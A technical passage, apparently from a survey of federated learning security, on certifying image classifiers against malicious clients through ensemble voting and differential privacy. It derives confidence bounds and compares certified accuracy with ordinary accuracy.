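| 5 | 200 | 99 or 100 | about 8.3 trillion | 129 |
| 10 | 100 | 49 or 50 | about 2.6 × 10²³ | 66 |

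When all subsets of size k = 2 vote, 292 malicious clients leave 708 honest ones, which form C(708, 2) = 250,278 pairs, just over half of the 499,500 total. With 293 malicious clients, the honest ones form 249,571 pairs, just under half. In general, the ceiling is about 1/(2k) of the clients for disjoint groups and about 1 − 2^(−1/k) for all subsets. For pairs, these are 25% and 29.3%. As k grows, the ceiling for all subsets approaches about 1.39 times the ceiling for disjoint groups.

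Smaller groups raise the ceiling in both systems, but each model then learns from fewer clients and is likely to make more mistakes, which makes large leads rarer. Hashing can also leave some groups empty when groups are small. If 1,000 clients fall into 500 groups at random, about 68 groups will on average receive no client. If those groups cast no vote, the ceiling drops from about 250 to about 216. Nakada and colleagues prevent this by placing one client in each group before they assign the rest.

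Reaching the higher ceiling for all subsets exactly soon takes too much computation. A server could conceivably train 499,500 small models, but not 8.3 trillion. For MNIST, Cao and colleagues used 1,000 clients in groups of ten, which gives an exact ceiling of 66, but they trained only 500 of the possible models. The uncertainty from sampling lowers the ceiling, so their certified accuracy reached zero at 61 malicious clients instead of 67.

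## Estimating certified accuracy with a stated confidence level

The exact certificate for overlapping groups requires the label probabilities p_y and p_z. Computing them exactly would mean training a model on every possible group, but n = 100 clients form 1.73 × 10^13 groups of k = 10, which is far too many. Cao and colleagues therefore train a random sample of N models and use their votes to bound the two probabilities. The resulting certificates hold with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

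### From sampled votes to a certificate

For d test examples and an error probability α, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The server draws N groups at random, each with k different clients, and trains one model on each group.
2. The N models vote on every test example. The label with the most votes becomes the candidate prediction y, and N_y is its number of votes.
3. From N_y and N, the server computes a lower bound L on p_y that has a probability of at most α/d of being too high.
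4. The server takes 1 − L as an upper bound on p_z, because the runner-up cannot have more than y leaves over.
5. If L is not above one half, the server abstains on this example.
6. Otherwise it tries m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and keeps the largest m for which L − (1 − L) > 2 − 2R(m), where R(m) is again the fraction of possible groups without a malicious client.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. A model trained on a random group votes for y with probability p_y, so the number of votes for y among N independent draws follows a binomial distribution. The server asks how small p_y could be without making the observed count too surprising. Formally, L is the value of p for which

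Pr(at least N_y votes for y out of N, if p_y = p) = α/d.

Any smaller value of p_y would make a count this high even less likely. The solution is a quantile of the beta distribution, which standard statistical software computes.

In 2021, Cao and colleagues used n = 1,000, k = 10, N = 500, d = 10,000 and α = 0.001 for MNIST, so α/d was 10^−7. With these settings, if 450 of the 500 models vote for y, the observed share is 90%, but L is only 0.815. The upper bound on the runner-up's share is 0.185, and the lead of 0.630 certifies m = 36. If the server knew that the full vote was split 90 to 10, it could certify m = 49, which is 13 more malicious clients than it can certify from the sample.

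The bound also determines when the server abstains. With these settings, y needs at least 309 of the 500 votes for L to exceed one half. The server therefore outputs no label for a vote of 300 to 200, even though y has a clear majority.

### Rounding to whole models

Cao and colleagues refine step 6. A label probability is a count of models divided by C(n, k), so it is a multiple of 1/C(n, k). The server can therefore round L up to the next multiple and 1 − L down to the previous one without making either bound less reliable.

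Rounding to whole models matters only when there are few possible groups. With ten clients in pairs there are 45, and certifying m = 2 requires a lead of more than 34 models. If L is 0.875, then y has at least 39.375 of the 45 models, which rounds up to 40, and the runner-up has at most 5.625, which rounds down to five. The lead is at least 35, so the server can certify m = 2. Without rounding, the guaranteed lead would be 33.75 and the server could certify only m = 1. For 1,000 clients in groups of ten, the possible vote shares are about 4 × 10^−24 apart, so rounding makes no practical difference.

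Once the server rounds, the certified level is tight in the same sense as the exact one.

### One set of models for the whole test set

Cao and colleagues use the same 500 models for every test example and divide the error probability among the examples, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Using a fresh sample of models for each example would be simplest, but would require training five million models for 10,000 examples.

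The correction works because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. Each of the d bounds is too high with probability at most α/d, so the chance that any of them is too high is at most d · α/d = α. The confidence theorem therefore states that the procedure returns an incorrect certified security level for at least one test example with probability at most α. This bound holds even if the errors are closely related, as they may well be when the same models classify every example.

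At α = 0.001, at most about one run in 1,000 would produce a set of certificates containing any mistake. In the other runs, every certificate is correct, so the CA@m curve is correct at every value of m.

Cao and colleagues write the theorem as a probability conditional on the server not abstaining, but it has to be read as the probability of issuing a wrong certificate. If two labels each have almost exactly half of the full vote, the server will nearly always abstain. In the very rare run where one label collects enough votes to be certified against one malicious client, the certificate is wrong, because one client can reach 1% of the groups and reverse the result. The error rate among certificates issued for that example is therefore 100%, although the chance of issuing one is tiny.

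The server uses the same votes to choose y, the label with the most votes, and to bound its probability, but the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to a label fixed in advance. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on noisy images by choosing the label with 100 samples and computing the bound from 100,000 new ones. In the federated procedure, the added chance of error is limited because the server only certifies a label with L above one half, and two labels cannot both reach that. The worst case is again two labels with about half the full vote each, where either could gain extra votes by chance. The chance of an error on one example is then at most 2α/d instead of α/d. The server can halve α to make up for this, which barely changes the certificates.

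### The ceiling that sampling imposes

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p_y = 1. If all N models vote for y, the equation for L becomes L^N = α/d, so

L = (α/d)^(1/N).

For the MNIST settings, this value is L = (10^−7)^(1/500) = 0.968. Step 6 then requires R(m) > 1.5 − L = 0.5317. R(60) is 0.5371 and R(61) is 0.5313, so no example can be certified against more than 60 malicious clients. This is why the curve that Cao and colleagues published reaches zero at 61.

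The next table gives the ceiling for other numbers of models, with the remaining settings unchanged.

| Models trained (N) | Error probability per example | L after a unanimous vote | Largest certifiable m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10^−7 | 0.511 | 1 |
| 100 | 10^−7 | 0.851 | 42 |
| 500 | 10^−7 | 0.968 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10^−7 | 0.984 | 63 |
| All subsets | none needed | 1 | 66 |
| 500, without dividing α by d | 10^−3 | 0.986 | 64 |

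The ceiling rises by 18 when N grows from 100 to 500, but by only 3 from 500 to 1,000. The certified accuracy that Cao and colleagues measured also improved significantly between 100 and 500 models and only marginally between 500 and 1,000.

A stricter confidence level lowers the ceiling only slightly. With 500 models, reducing α from 10^−3 to 10^−6 would lower it from 60 to 58. Dividing α by d to cover the whole test set lowers the ceiling by four malicious clients. The reduction is somewhat larger for contested examples. The vote of 450 out of 500 certifies m = 36, but would certify m = 42 if that example alone used the full α. Oddly, this means the size of the test set affects the certificates. With 1,000 test examples instead of 10,000, each would get a larger share of α, and the ceiling would be 61.

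With too few models, the server must abstain on every image, even if all the models agree. L exceeds one half after a unanimous vote only if N is greater than ln(d/α)/ln 2, which is 23.3 for the MNIST settings. The server therefore needs at least 24 models to avoid abstaining on all 10,000 images.

This minimum explains why FLCert-P could not certify even one malicious client on the smartphone activity data with 15 models. In *FLCert*, Cao and colleagues report the same failure on CIFAR-10 with 20 models, each trained on five of the 100 clients. Even a unanimous vote of 20 gives only L = 0.447 at the 10^−7 level, so no outcome could have produced a certificate. The server would have needed at least 24 models to output any label and 27 to certify m = 1. For the activity data, which had about 2,575 test examples, the minimums are 22 and 26 models, respectively.

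The limits also help explain why, with 1,000 clients, 500 models and two clients per group on average, FLCert-D, which uses disjoint groups, had higher certified accuracy at small m, while FLCert-P, which uses random groups, had higher certified accuracy at large m. If two labels split the vote 260 to 240, FLCert-D can certify m = 9 or 10, depending on which label wins ties, but FLCert-P has to abstain because 260 is short of the 309 votes it needs. If the vote is unanimous, FLCert-D can certify at most 250 malicious clients and FLCert-P can certify 270, even though sampling has lowered its limit from 292.

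### A separate bound for the runner-up

Step 4 assumes the worst case, in which all the votes that y did not get go to one other label. Cohen and colleagues found this reasonable for noisy images, where most of the remaining probability usually went to a single runner-up. When the remaining votes are spread over several labels, the assumption ignores useful information.

The alternative is to compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for y and a separate upper bound for z, each with half of the allowed error probability. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the server can use the label with the second-highest count without knowing which label is the true runner-up. That count is at least as high as the true runner-up's, so its upper bound is at least as large. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with noisy images,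 separate bounds raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

Suppose 300 of the 500 models vote for y and five other labels get 40 votes each. The standard procedure abstains because y needs at least 309 votes. Bounding p_y and p_z separately, with an error probability of 5 × 10^−8 each, gives p_y at least 0.480 and p_z at most 0.162. The lead is therefore at least 0.318, which certifies m = 17. For a unanimous vote, splitting the error probability between two bounds lowers L from 0.968 to 0.967, and the largest certified m remains 60.

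Cao and colleagues say they chose 1 − L to keep the error for the pair of bounds within α/d. But their theorem holds for any valid pair, so separate bounds would not require a new proof of the certificate itself. Certificates for noisy images often use other pairs. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness as a security guarantee, describes certificates that use a method from 1965 to bound the top two labels simultaneously.

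### Tighter, looser and sequential intervals

The Clopper-Pearson bound is a good choice when votes are nearly unanimous. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, N_y/N − √(ln(d/α)/(2N)), but it subtracts the same amount from every vote share. With 500 models at the 10^−7 level, that amount is 0.127, so a unanimous vote gives L = 0.873 and a ceiling of 45. The empirical Bernstein inequality adjusts to the observed spread and does better. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) recommends it over Hoeffding's for votes with low variance. The table compares five methods on a unanimous vote of 500.

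| Method | L | Largest certifiable m |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.873 | 45 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.925 | 53 |
| Betting sequence | 0.961 | 59 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.968 | 60 |
| Randomized Clopper-Pearson | varies | usually 61 |

No deterministic method can do better than Clopper-Pearson here. If the true p_y were 0.9686 and the rest of the vote went to one rival, the lead would be just too small for m = 61, but a unanimous vote of 500 would still occur with probability about 1.2 × 10^−7. A rule that certified m = 61 after every unanimous vote would therefore exceed the permitted error probability of 10^−7.

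Liang bounds the lead p_y − p_z directly instead of bounding each probability. This can help when votes are contested, but some of the reported gains are hard to accept. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stays at 53.8% at four radii where the standard method gives zero. The standard method reaches zero at the radius where even unanimous votes are not enough to certify a prediction, and a valid deterministic interval cannot extend that radius by much. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead tightens certificates by partitioning the classes to obtain intervals with exact coverage.

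Voráček uses a random number to improve on the deterministic limit. Clopper-Pearson is conservative because a vote of N models has only N + 1 possible outcomes, so the actual error probability is often below the permitted one. For a unanimous vote, the randomized version draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses L = (α/(dW))^(1/N). The error probability then equals the permitted one, and Voráček proves that no interval can be better. For federated learning the gain is small, about one malicious client at the ceiling, and identical votes may get different certificates. The server must also keep the first W it draws, because redrawing until the result looks good would invalidate the guarantee.

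Sequential methods are useful when a server might train 100 models, look at the curve, and train more if the curve is disappointing. If the server applies Clopper-Pearson at the full α/d each time, each look adds another chance of error, and the total error probability may exceed α. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new sample, that are all correct simultaneously with probability 1 − α. Voráček builds one from imaginary bets. For each candidate value of p_y, a gambler bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if that value were right. A gambler is unlikely to win much in a fair game, so the method discards the value once the gambler's money reaches 1/α times the initial stake.

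In tests on noisy CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, the betting method needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image was robust, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. Certification normally uses 100,000 samples per image. *RRISE* (2026) still describes sampling for each input as taking too much computation for applications that need quick answers, and lists early stopping and smaller sample budgets for easy inputs as remedies.

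In federated learning, each sample is an entire training run, but one trained model can vote on every test example with almost no extra computation. Stopping early on an easy example therefore saves no training if harder examples still need more models. A sequence is useful because it lets the server decide when to stop training for the whole test set. With a betting sequence at level α/d for each example, the server could inspect the full curve after every new model. At 500 models, using these sequences would lower the ceiling from 60 to 59.

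### Allowing a few wrong certificates

Cohen and colleagues do not divide α among the test examples. They certify each image with an error probability of 0.001 and report the share that is correct and certified, which they call approximate certified accuracy. Among 10,000 examples, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average. Cohen and colleagues then prove a correction for the test set as a whole. If the approximate value is A, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

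(1/(1 − α)) · (A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/d) − ln(1/ρ)/(3d)).

With α = ρ = 0.001, d = 10,000 and A = 88%, the result is 87.8%. Losing 0.2 percentage points seems worthwhile for the higher ceiling of 64.

However, the correction does not carry over to federated learning. Its proof assumes that errors on different examples are independent, which holds for noisy images because each one gets its own noise. In the federated procedure, all test examples share the same N models, so one unlucky draw of groups can produce many wrong certificates at once. In an extreme case, 1,000 nearly identical images would get identical votes, and their certificates would all be right or all be wrong.

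The server can still allow a somewhat larger error probability per example when the errors are not independent. The expected number of wrong certificates is at most d times that probability, however the errors are related. If the server uses 10^−5 per example instead of 10^−7, it expects at most 0.1 wrong certificates among 10,000. By Markov's inequality, the probability of 100 or more is then at most 0.001. The server could therefore subtract one percentage point from the reported CA@m and keep 99.9% confidence at any chosen m. This would raise the ceiling on m by two malicious clients, to 62, but no one could rely on an individual example's certificate near that ceiling, so the Bonferroni correction seems the better default.

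### Error from the test set

The confidence level 1 − α refers only to the random choice of groups. It covers the certificates for the d examples in the test set, but a different test set would give a different CA@m.

If the test examples are independent draws from the population of interest, a binomial interval describes this second uncertainty. For the published value of 88% at m = 20 on MNIST, with 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.88 · 0.12/10,000), or 0.32 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 87.4% to 88.6%. With 500 test examples, the margin would be about ±2.8 points. These intervals apply to one value of m. For the whole curve at once, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of ±1.4 points at 95% confidence with 10,000 examples.

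Test examples are not always independent. The activity data come from 30 people, each of whom contributed to both the training set and the test set. An interval based on about 2,575 test examples estimates how well the system would do on further recordings of these people, but it gives little information about how well it would do on a new person, for whom the relevant sample size is closer to 30.

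New inputs also need their own share of the error budget, because the theorem covers only the d examples among which the server divided α. If the server then certified a million new inputs, each at the 10^−7 level, the chance of at least one error among them could reach 10%.

Randomness in training also causes certified accuracy to vary. In *FLCert*, Cao and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment 50 times, with new seeds for the hash function and training each time. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was small compared with its average. This check is useful because α does not account for variation between seeds.

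### The sampled models and the full vote

The theorem concerns the vote among all C(n, k) possible models. A server that has trained only 500 of them will presumably also use those 500 to predict, and their vote can differ from the full vote.

The distinction is easy to miss because the guarantee for the full vote does not depend on which groups the server draws. Cao and colleagues point out that it holds even if some clients are in none of the sampled groups. Such omissions are common when groups are small. If the server draws 500 pairs from 1,000 clients, it leaves out about 370 clients on average. Their data do not affect the sampled models, but these clients still count in the full vote.

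Suppose all possible models agree on the right label for an example, and an attacker controls 60 clients before the server draws the groups. Each group of ten then has a 53.7% chance of containing no malicious clients. The right label still wins the full vote, 53.7% to 46.3%, even if every affected model switches to the same wrong label. But in a sample of 500 models, the number of unaffected models has a mean of 269 and a standard deviation of 11, so the right label has about a 5% chance of losing or tying the sampled vote. With 50 malicious clients, that chance is below one in 100,000. The difference between the sampled and full votes therefore matters mainly for examples near the limit of their certificate.

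Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness for noisy images. Their prediction procedure abstains unless the top label is clearly ahead, so an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make it abstain by making the top two labels almost equally likely. They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top label keeps a safe margin. The federated server has the same options. If it outputs a label only when that label gets at least 309 of the 500 sampled votes, an attack within the certified level can make it abstain but has at most a 10^−7 chance of making it output a given wrong label.

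### An attacker who sees the groups

The calculations for the sampled vote assume that the attacker chooses clients without knowing the groups. Cao and colleagues do not analyse an attacker who learns the groups first, so the analysis below is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

The certificate for the full vote still holds because it covers every set of m clients. It may not hold for the sampled vote, because the 500 groups are no longer random to the attacker.

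With 500 groups of ten drawn from 1,000 clients, a client belongs to five groups on average, but about five clients will be in 12 or more. An attacker must reach 250 groups to force a tie against a unanimous vote. The attacker would start with these five or so clients, then keep adding whichever client belongs to the most groups not yet reached. A rough calculation suggests that about 30 clients would be enough. The sampled vote could therefore fail against half as many malicious clients as the certificate for the full vote allows.

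Once the groups are fixed, the server can compute a separate certificate for the models it uses. It counts how many groups each client belongs to and adds up the m largest counts, as Wang and colleagues did for pieces of training data. If twice that sum is smaller than the lead in votes, no m clients can change the result. For a typical draw, this certifies a unanimous vote against about 22 malicious clients. The certificate has no error probability because it covers only the groups the server drew.

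The weakness comes from uneven membership. If the server arranged the 500 groups so that every client belonged to exactly five, 49 malicious clients could reach at most 245 groups, and a unanimous vote would be safe against all 49. A hundred disjoint groups of ten reach practically the same ceiling with a fifth of the training. Therefore, if the attacker knows the groups, the deployed models from random sampling can provably withstand no more malicious clients than those from FLCert-D.

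## Certified accuracy at m = 0 and ordinary accuracy

With no malicious clients, there is no attack to rule out. CA@0 can still differ from test accuracy, depending on how the server forms its groups and how many models it trains.

Suppose a server has 10,000 test images and trains 500 models on random groups of clients, with α = 0.001. As the previous section explained, the server abstains unless the leading label gets at least 309 of the 500 votes. The table gives made-up results for the case where every client is honest.

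| Measure | Correct images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all clients | 9,800 | 98% |
| Plurality vote of the 500 group models | 9,500 | 95% |
| CA@0 (correct, with at least 309 votes) | 9,300 | 93% |

The defence lowers accuracy from 98% to 95% because each group model learns from fewer clients than the single model does, and voting makes up only part of the loss. Certified accuracy at m = 0 is lower still, at 93%, because on 200 images the right label won the vote too narrowly for the server to prove that it would also win among all possible groups.

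The defence always means fewer correct labels for users, because it makes the models themselves worse. Whether certification reduces the number further depends on what the deployed system does with a close vote. If the system outputs the leading label anyway, users get 95% accuracy, although the server can prove only 93%. If it abstains, users get the right label for 93% of images but also see fewer wrong labels. For example, if 300 of the 500 images that the vote gets wrong also fall short of 309 votes, the system answers 9,500 images and is right on 97.9% of them.

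The defence could in principle raise accuracy, since a vote can correct the mistakes of individual models. CA@0 cannot exceed the accuracy of the sampled vote, because an image counts towards CA@0 only if the right label won that vote.

### The price of the defence

In 2021, Cao and colleagues found that a single model trained with FedAvg was more accurate at m = 0 than their ensemble. They attribute this to each group model being trained on a small share of the clients. On MNIST, a group had ten of the 1,000 clients, or about 600 of the 60,000 training images on average. Larger groups raised the ensemble's accuracy at m = 0. In 2022, Cao and colleagues again found that the single model was more accurate at m = 0, and that using more groups lowered the ensemble's clean accuracy further. This is expected with disjoint groups, because more groups leave fewer clients in each.

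Jia and colleagues saw the same pattern in bagging, where accuracy without poisoning rose with the number of training examples per model. When they built their CIFAR-10 models on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose significantly, even though each model was trained on only 100 CIFAR-10 images. This assumes that nobody has poisoned the pretrained network. In federated learning, a public starting model could help small groups of clients in the same way, under the same assumption.

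The mix of clients in each group can matter more than the amount of data. Nakada and colleagues gave each of 100 clients 50 MNIST images of just two digits, so that 20 clients had only zeros and ones, another 20 had only twos and threes, and so on. They compared three ways of dividing the same 100 clients into 20 disjoint groups. Groups that mixed clients with different digits reached a clean accuracy of 90.2%, random groups reached 89.7%, and groups of clients with the same two digits reached only 26.7%.

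The vote explains most of that collapse. When each group is trained on only two digits, just four of the 20 groups have seen a 9, so an image of a 9 will probably get at most four correct votes. The four groups trained only on zeros and ones will vote 0 or 1, and if they agree, they tie with the 9. Ties go to the smaller digit, which benefits zeros and ones most. Together they make up 21% of the MNIST test set, not far below the measured 26.7%.

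Nakada and colleagues also varied the number of groups from 1 to 100, this time with 500 images per client, and reported the area under the certified accuracy curve for each number. A single group is one model trained on all clients, so the results allow a rough estimate of how much clean accuracy is lost to the defence. With one group, the curve falls from its starting value to zero at m = 1. If straight lines join the points, the area is half the starting value, so the reported 47.25 corresponds to a clean accuracy of about 94.5%. With 20 mixed groups, the area was 852.67. Since the curve never rises, and only images of a 0 can count at m = 10, clean accuracy must have been at least 88.7%. The defence therefore lowered clean accuracy by at most about six percentage points.

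### When CA@0 equals the ensemble's accuracy

With disjoint groups, certified accuracy at m = 0 equals ordinary accuracy. The server counts every vote, and the formula for m* gives at least zero for whichever label wins, so every correct prediction is certified at m = 0. The 90.2% that Nakada and colleagues measured is therefore both CA@0 and the clean accuracy of the ensemble.

The same is true, apart from ties, when the server trains a model on every possible group of k clients. A prediction gets no certificate when labels tie exactly, although FLCert-P would sometimes pick the right label by chance.

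When the server trains models on only a sample of the possible client groups, CA@0 can be lower than the ensemble's accuracy. The two papers that established the measure differ on this point. In 2021, Cao and colleagues wrote that CA@0 reduces to standard accuracy, with no exception for sampling. This is true for their smartphone activity data, where they trained a model on every possible pair of users, but not in general for their MNIST results, which came from 500 sampled models and a procedure that can abstain. In 2022, Cao and colleagues correctly limited the statement to deterministic cases.

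"Standard accuracy" in these statements can only mean the ensemble's accuracy. CA@0 is not the accuracy of a single model trained on all clients, even when the certificates are exact.

### How sampling lowers CA@0

The number of votes the server needs to output a label depends on how many models it trains. The next table assumes 10,000 test examples and α = 0.001.

| Models trained (N) | Votes needed to avoid abstaining | Share of the vote |
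|---|---|---|
| 20 | impossible | none is enough |
| 24 | 24 | 100% |
| 50 | 44 | 88% |
| 100 | 76 | 76% |
| 500 | 309 | 61.8% |
| 1,000 | 583 | 58.3% |

Certification lowers accuracy by the share of test examples on which the right label wins the vote but with less than the required number. This loss is small on an easy task where the models nearly always agree. It is larger on a harder task or with smaller groups, because close votes are more common. Nakada and colleagues cite the low certified accuracy of sampled groups at small m, and the computation needed to train so many models, as reasons for choosing disjoint groups.

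For a fixed group size, training more models reduces the accuracy lost to certification without changing the quality of each model. But when the groups are disjoint, training more models makes each group smaller, which increases the accuracy lost to the defence. A claim that more models raise or lower accuracy at m = 0 is therefore hard to interpret without the group size.

Under the procedure of Cao and colleagues, training more models cannot fully close the gap between certified accuracy at m = 0 and ordinary accuracy. The required share of the vote approaches one half as N grows but never drops below it, because the procedure assumes that one runner-up holds all the remaining votes. Suppose 45% of all possible models choose the right label and no other label has more than 20%. The right label easily wins the full vote, but a server that samples groups will almost always abstain, and training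 more models makes abstention even more likely.

The bagging procedure of Jia and colleagues avoids this problem. It bounds the runner-up's share separately, so with enough models it would output the right label in the example, even though that label gets only 45% of the vote. As N grows, the accuracy lost to certification under this rule approaches zero, except on examples where the full vote is tied.

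### Twenty models on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiment in *FLCert* is an extreme case. Cao and colleagues sampled only 20 models, so even a unanimous vote gives L = 0.447, as the previous section showed. The server therefore abstains on every image, and CA@0 is zero even if all 20 models classify every image correctly. A separate bound for the runner-up would not help, because after 20 votes a label with no votes could still have a probability of up to 0.553.

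FLCert-P's certified accuracy is therefore zero at every m. FLCert-D uses 20 disjoint groups of about five clients, and its CA@0 equals the accuracy of its vote. Its models train on about as much data as those of FLCert-P, so the two votes are probably about equally accurate. A reader who mistook CA@0 for ordinary accuracy would wrongly conclude that FLCert-P had learned nothing.

Lowering the confidence level from 99.9% to 99% would raise CA@0 from zero to the share of images that all 20 models classify correctly. The error probability per image would be 10^−6, and a unanimous vote would give L = 0.501. Cutting the test set to 1,000 images instead would give the same L. Neither change involves new training or makes the system more robust. CA@1 would still be zero, because certifying a label against one malicious client requires L to be above 0.55.

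CA@0 was also zero on the activity data in 2022, because even a unanimous vote of the 15 sampled models gives only L = 0.374. The 2021 experiment on the same data used every possible pair, so CA@0 was the accuracy of the vote, apart from ties.

### What to print beside CA@0

An evaluator who samples groups should report the accuracy of the plurality vote without abstention next to CA@0. This requires no extra work, because the server has already counted the votes. If the vote is accurate but CA@0 is close to zero, the server has probably trained too few models. If both are low, the models are poor. The evaluator should also report the share of abstentions, since a CA@0 of 80% could mean that the system answers wrongly a fifth of the time or that it abstains a fifth of the time. Reporting N, k, d and α lets readers check how many votes a label needed. With disjoint groups, the vote's accuracy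 equals CA@0, so the evaluator can report one number and note that they are equal.

Comparing the defence with a single model trained on all clients shows how much the defence reduces accuracy, provided that both use the same training method. Nakada and colleagues trained the single model and all the group models with SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects for client updates that diverge because the clients have different data. If only the group models had used SCAFFOLD, its benefit could have hidden part of the reduction.

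Defences are also hard to compare when they start from different accuracies, because the one that starts higher has more room to fall. When Jia and colleagues compared bagging with earlier certified defences, they tuned the earlier methods so that all had similar certified accuracy at zero poisoned examples, then compared the rest of the curves. The same approach works for CA@m, but matching CA@0 alone could pair an accurate ensemble that has too few sampled models with a less accurate one that has enough. The evaluator should therefore match the accuracy of the votes and use the same N and α for both.

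## Certificates from training noise and differential privacy

Voting-based certificates limit how many models a malicious client can affect, while others rely on random noise, added during training, to limit how much each client can change a single model. Two defences use noise this way and report certified accuracy, but only one produces a CA@m as defined above.

### Differential privacy for whole clients

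Differential privacy is a standard for hiding any one person's contribution to a computation. User-level differential privacy applies it to a client's entire data. Let M(C) be the model that a randomized training procedure M produces from the clients C. The procedure satisfies user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(C) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(C′) ∈ E] + δ

for every set E of possible models and any C and C′ that differ in one client. With ε = 0.5 and δ near zero, changing one client can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

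Xie and colleagues add two steps to FedAvg. The server first clips each client's update, shrinking any update longer than a threshold S to length S. It then sums the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σS to every parameter, and divides by the number of participating clients. Clipping limits how much one client can contribute, and the noise hides that contribution. Adding more noise lowers ε, which grows with the number of rounds. The scheme relies on an honest server, but malicious clients can send any update.

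A malicious client replaces an honest one, and replacing one clipped update with another can change the sum by as much as 2S, while adding or removing an update changes it by at most S. Xie and colleagues assume a maximum change of S when they calculate ε, so their ε may cover only adding or removing a client. If so, each malicious client counts as two changes, and the numbers of certified clients given below should be halved. This objection follows from the definitions and is not a published result.

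### From privacy to a number of clients

A model gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. Let F_A be the average confidence in the predicted label A over the random outcomes of honest training, and F_B the same average for the runner-up label B.

The privacy inequality also holds for these averages. For m malicious clients, Xie and colleagues apply it m times, changing one client at a time, a step known as group privacy. If F′ denotes the averages after the attack, then

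F_A ≤ e^(mε) · F′_A + δ_m and F′_B ≤ e^(mε) · F_B + δ_m,

where δ_m = δ · (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The first inequality limits how far A can fall and the second how far B can rise. Label A is safe if its lowest possible value is above B's highest, and solving for m gives the condition m < K, with

K = (1/(2ε)) · ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

The certified security level m* is the largest whole number below K.

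Suppose ε = 0.5, F_A = 0.9, F_B = 0.05 and δ is negligible. Then K = ln 18, or about 2.9, so m* is 2. Two malicious clients could at worst lower F_A to 0.33 and raise F_B to 0.14. With three, the bounds are 0.20 and 0.22, so the proof fails.

The formula is conservative, since K certifies only two malicious clients but the prediction is also safe at m = 3. The same inequality limits the total confidence in all labels other than A, which starts at 0.1. Three malicious clients can raise that total to at most 0.1 · e^1.5 ≈ 0.45, so the confidence in A stays at or above 0.55 and A remains the predicted label.

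A single pair (ε, δ) also describes the noise only roughly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, and chooses the most favourable point on that curve for each bound. Its certificates for private training cover a number of added and removed training examples, but the same mathematics would apply to clients, given a privacy profile for adding and removing clients.

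### Why more privacy first helps and then hurts

For fixed confidences, a smaller ε gives a larger K. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the models less accurate and brings F_A and F_B closer together.

Xie and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in their MNIST experiment on zeros and ones, where 20 of the 200 clients took part in each of three rounds. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula with their δ of 0.0029, shows the largest m that any image could reach if every model were completely confident.

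| Noise σ | ε | Clean accuracy | Ceiling on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 99.7% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.85 | 99.6% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 98.9% | 3 |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 97.4% | 4 |
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 89.2% | 6 |
| 3.0 | 0.28 | 72.8% | 8 |

Real models fall short of the ceiling, and the gap is largest when there is a lot of noise. Suppose an image has confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 at ε = 1.85, 0.95 and 0.05 at ε = 0.63, and 0.7 and 0.3 at ε = 0.28. The values of K are then 1.2, 2.3 and 1.5, so the middle setting certifies the prediction against two malicious clients and the others against only one.

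The measurements followed this pattern. On MNIST, certified accuracy at m = 2 was highest at ε = 0.63. The maximum of about four clients mentioned earlier comes from this setting, though Xie and colleagues also report about five at ε near 0.4. On CIFAR-10, where the task was to tell airplanes from birds, the largest certified m came at ε = 0.145, but clean accuracy there was only 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing ε to maximise the certified m can therefore produce a poor classifier.

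Anything that makes the private model more accurate at the same ε also improves the certificates. When clients had more varied data, both accuracy and the largest certified m fell. Xie and colleagues needed a larger ε to keep reasonable accuracy with all ten classes instead of two, and they could certify robustness against fewer malicious clients.

### Estimating the average confidences

Nobody can calculate F_A and F_B exactly for a neural network, so Xie and colleagues estimated them by running the full training procedure 1,000 times and averaging the models' confidences. They treated these averages as exact in their main curves, but also published curves that allow for sampling error, using Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence.

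With 1,000 models, the allowance lowers F_A and raises F_B by 0.048 each. At ε = 0.63, this reduces K from 4.5 to 2.3 even for an image on which every model is completely confident, so the ceiling drops from four clients to two. The 99% confidence also applies to each image separately. Requiring 99.9% confidence across all 2,115 zeros and ones in the MNIST test set, the standard that Cao and colleagues used for voting, would lower the ceiling to one client.

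The next table shows certified accuracy on the airplane and bird images, which Xie and colleagues estimated from 100 models per setting.

| ε | Accuracy without attack | CA@2 | CA@3 | CA@5 | CA@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.05% | 17.65% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 87.35% | 28.15% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86.45% | 37.75% | 11.45% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.85% | 0.35% | 0% |

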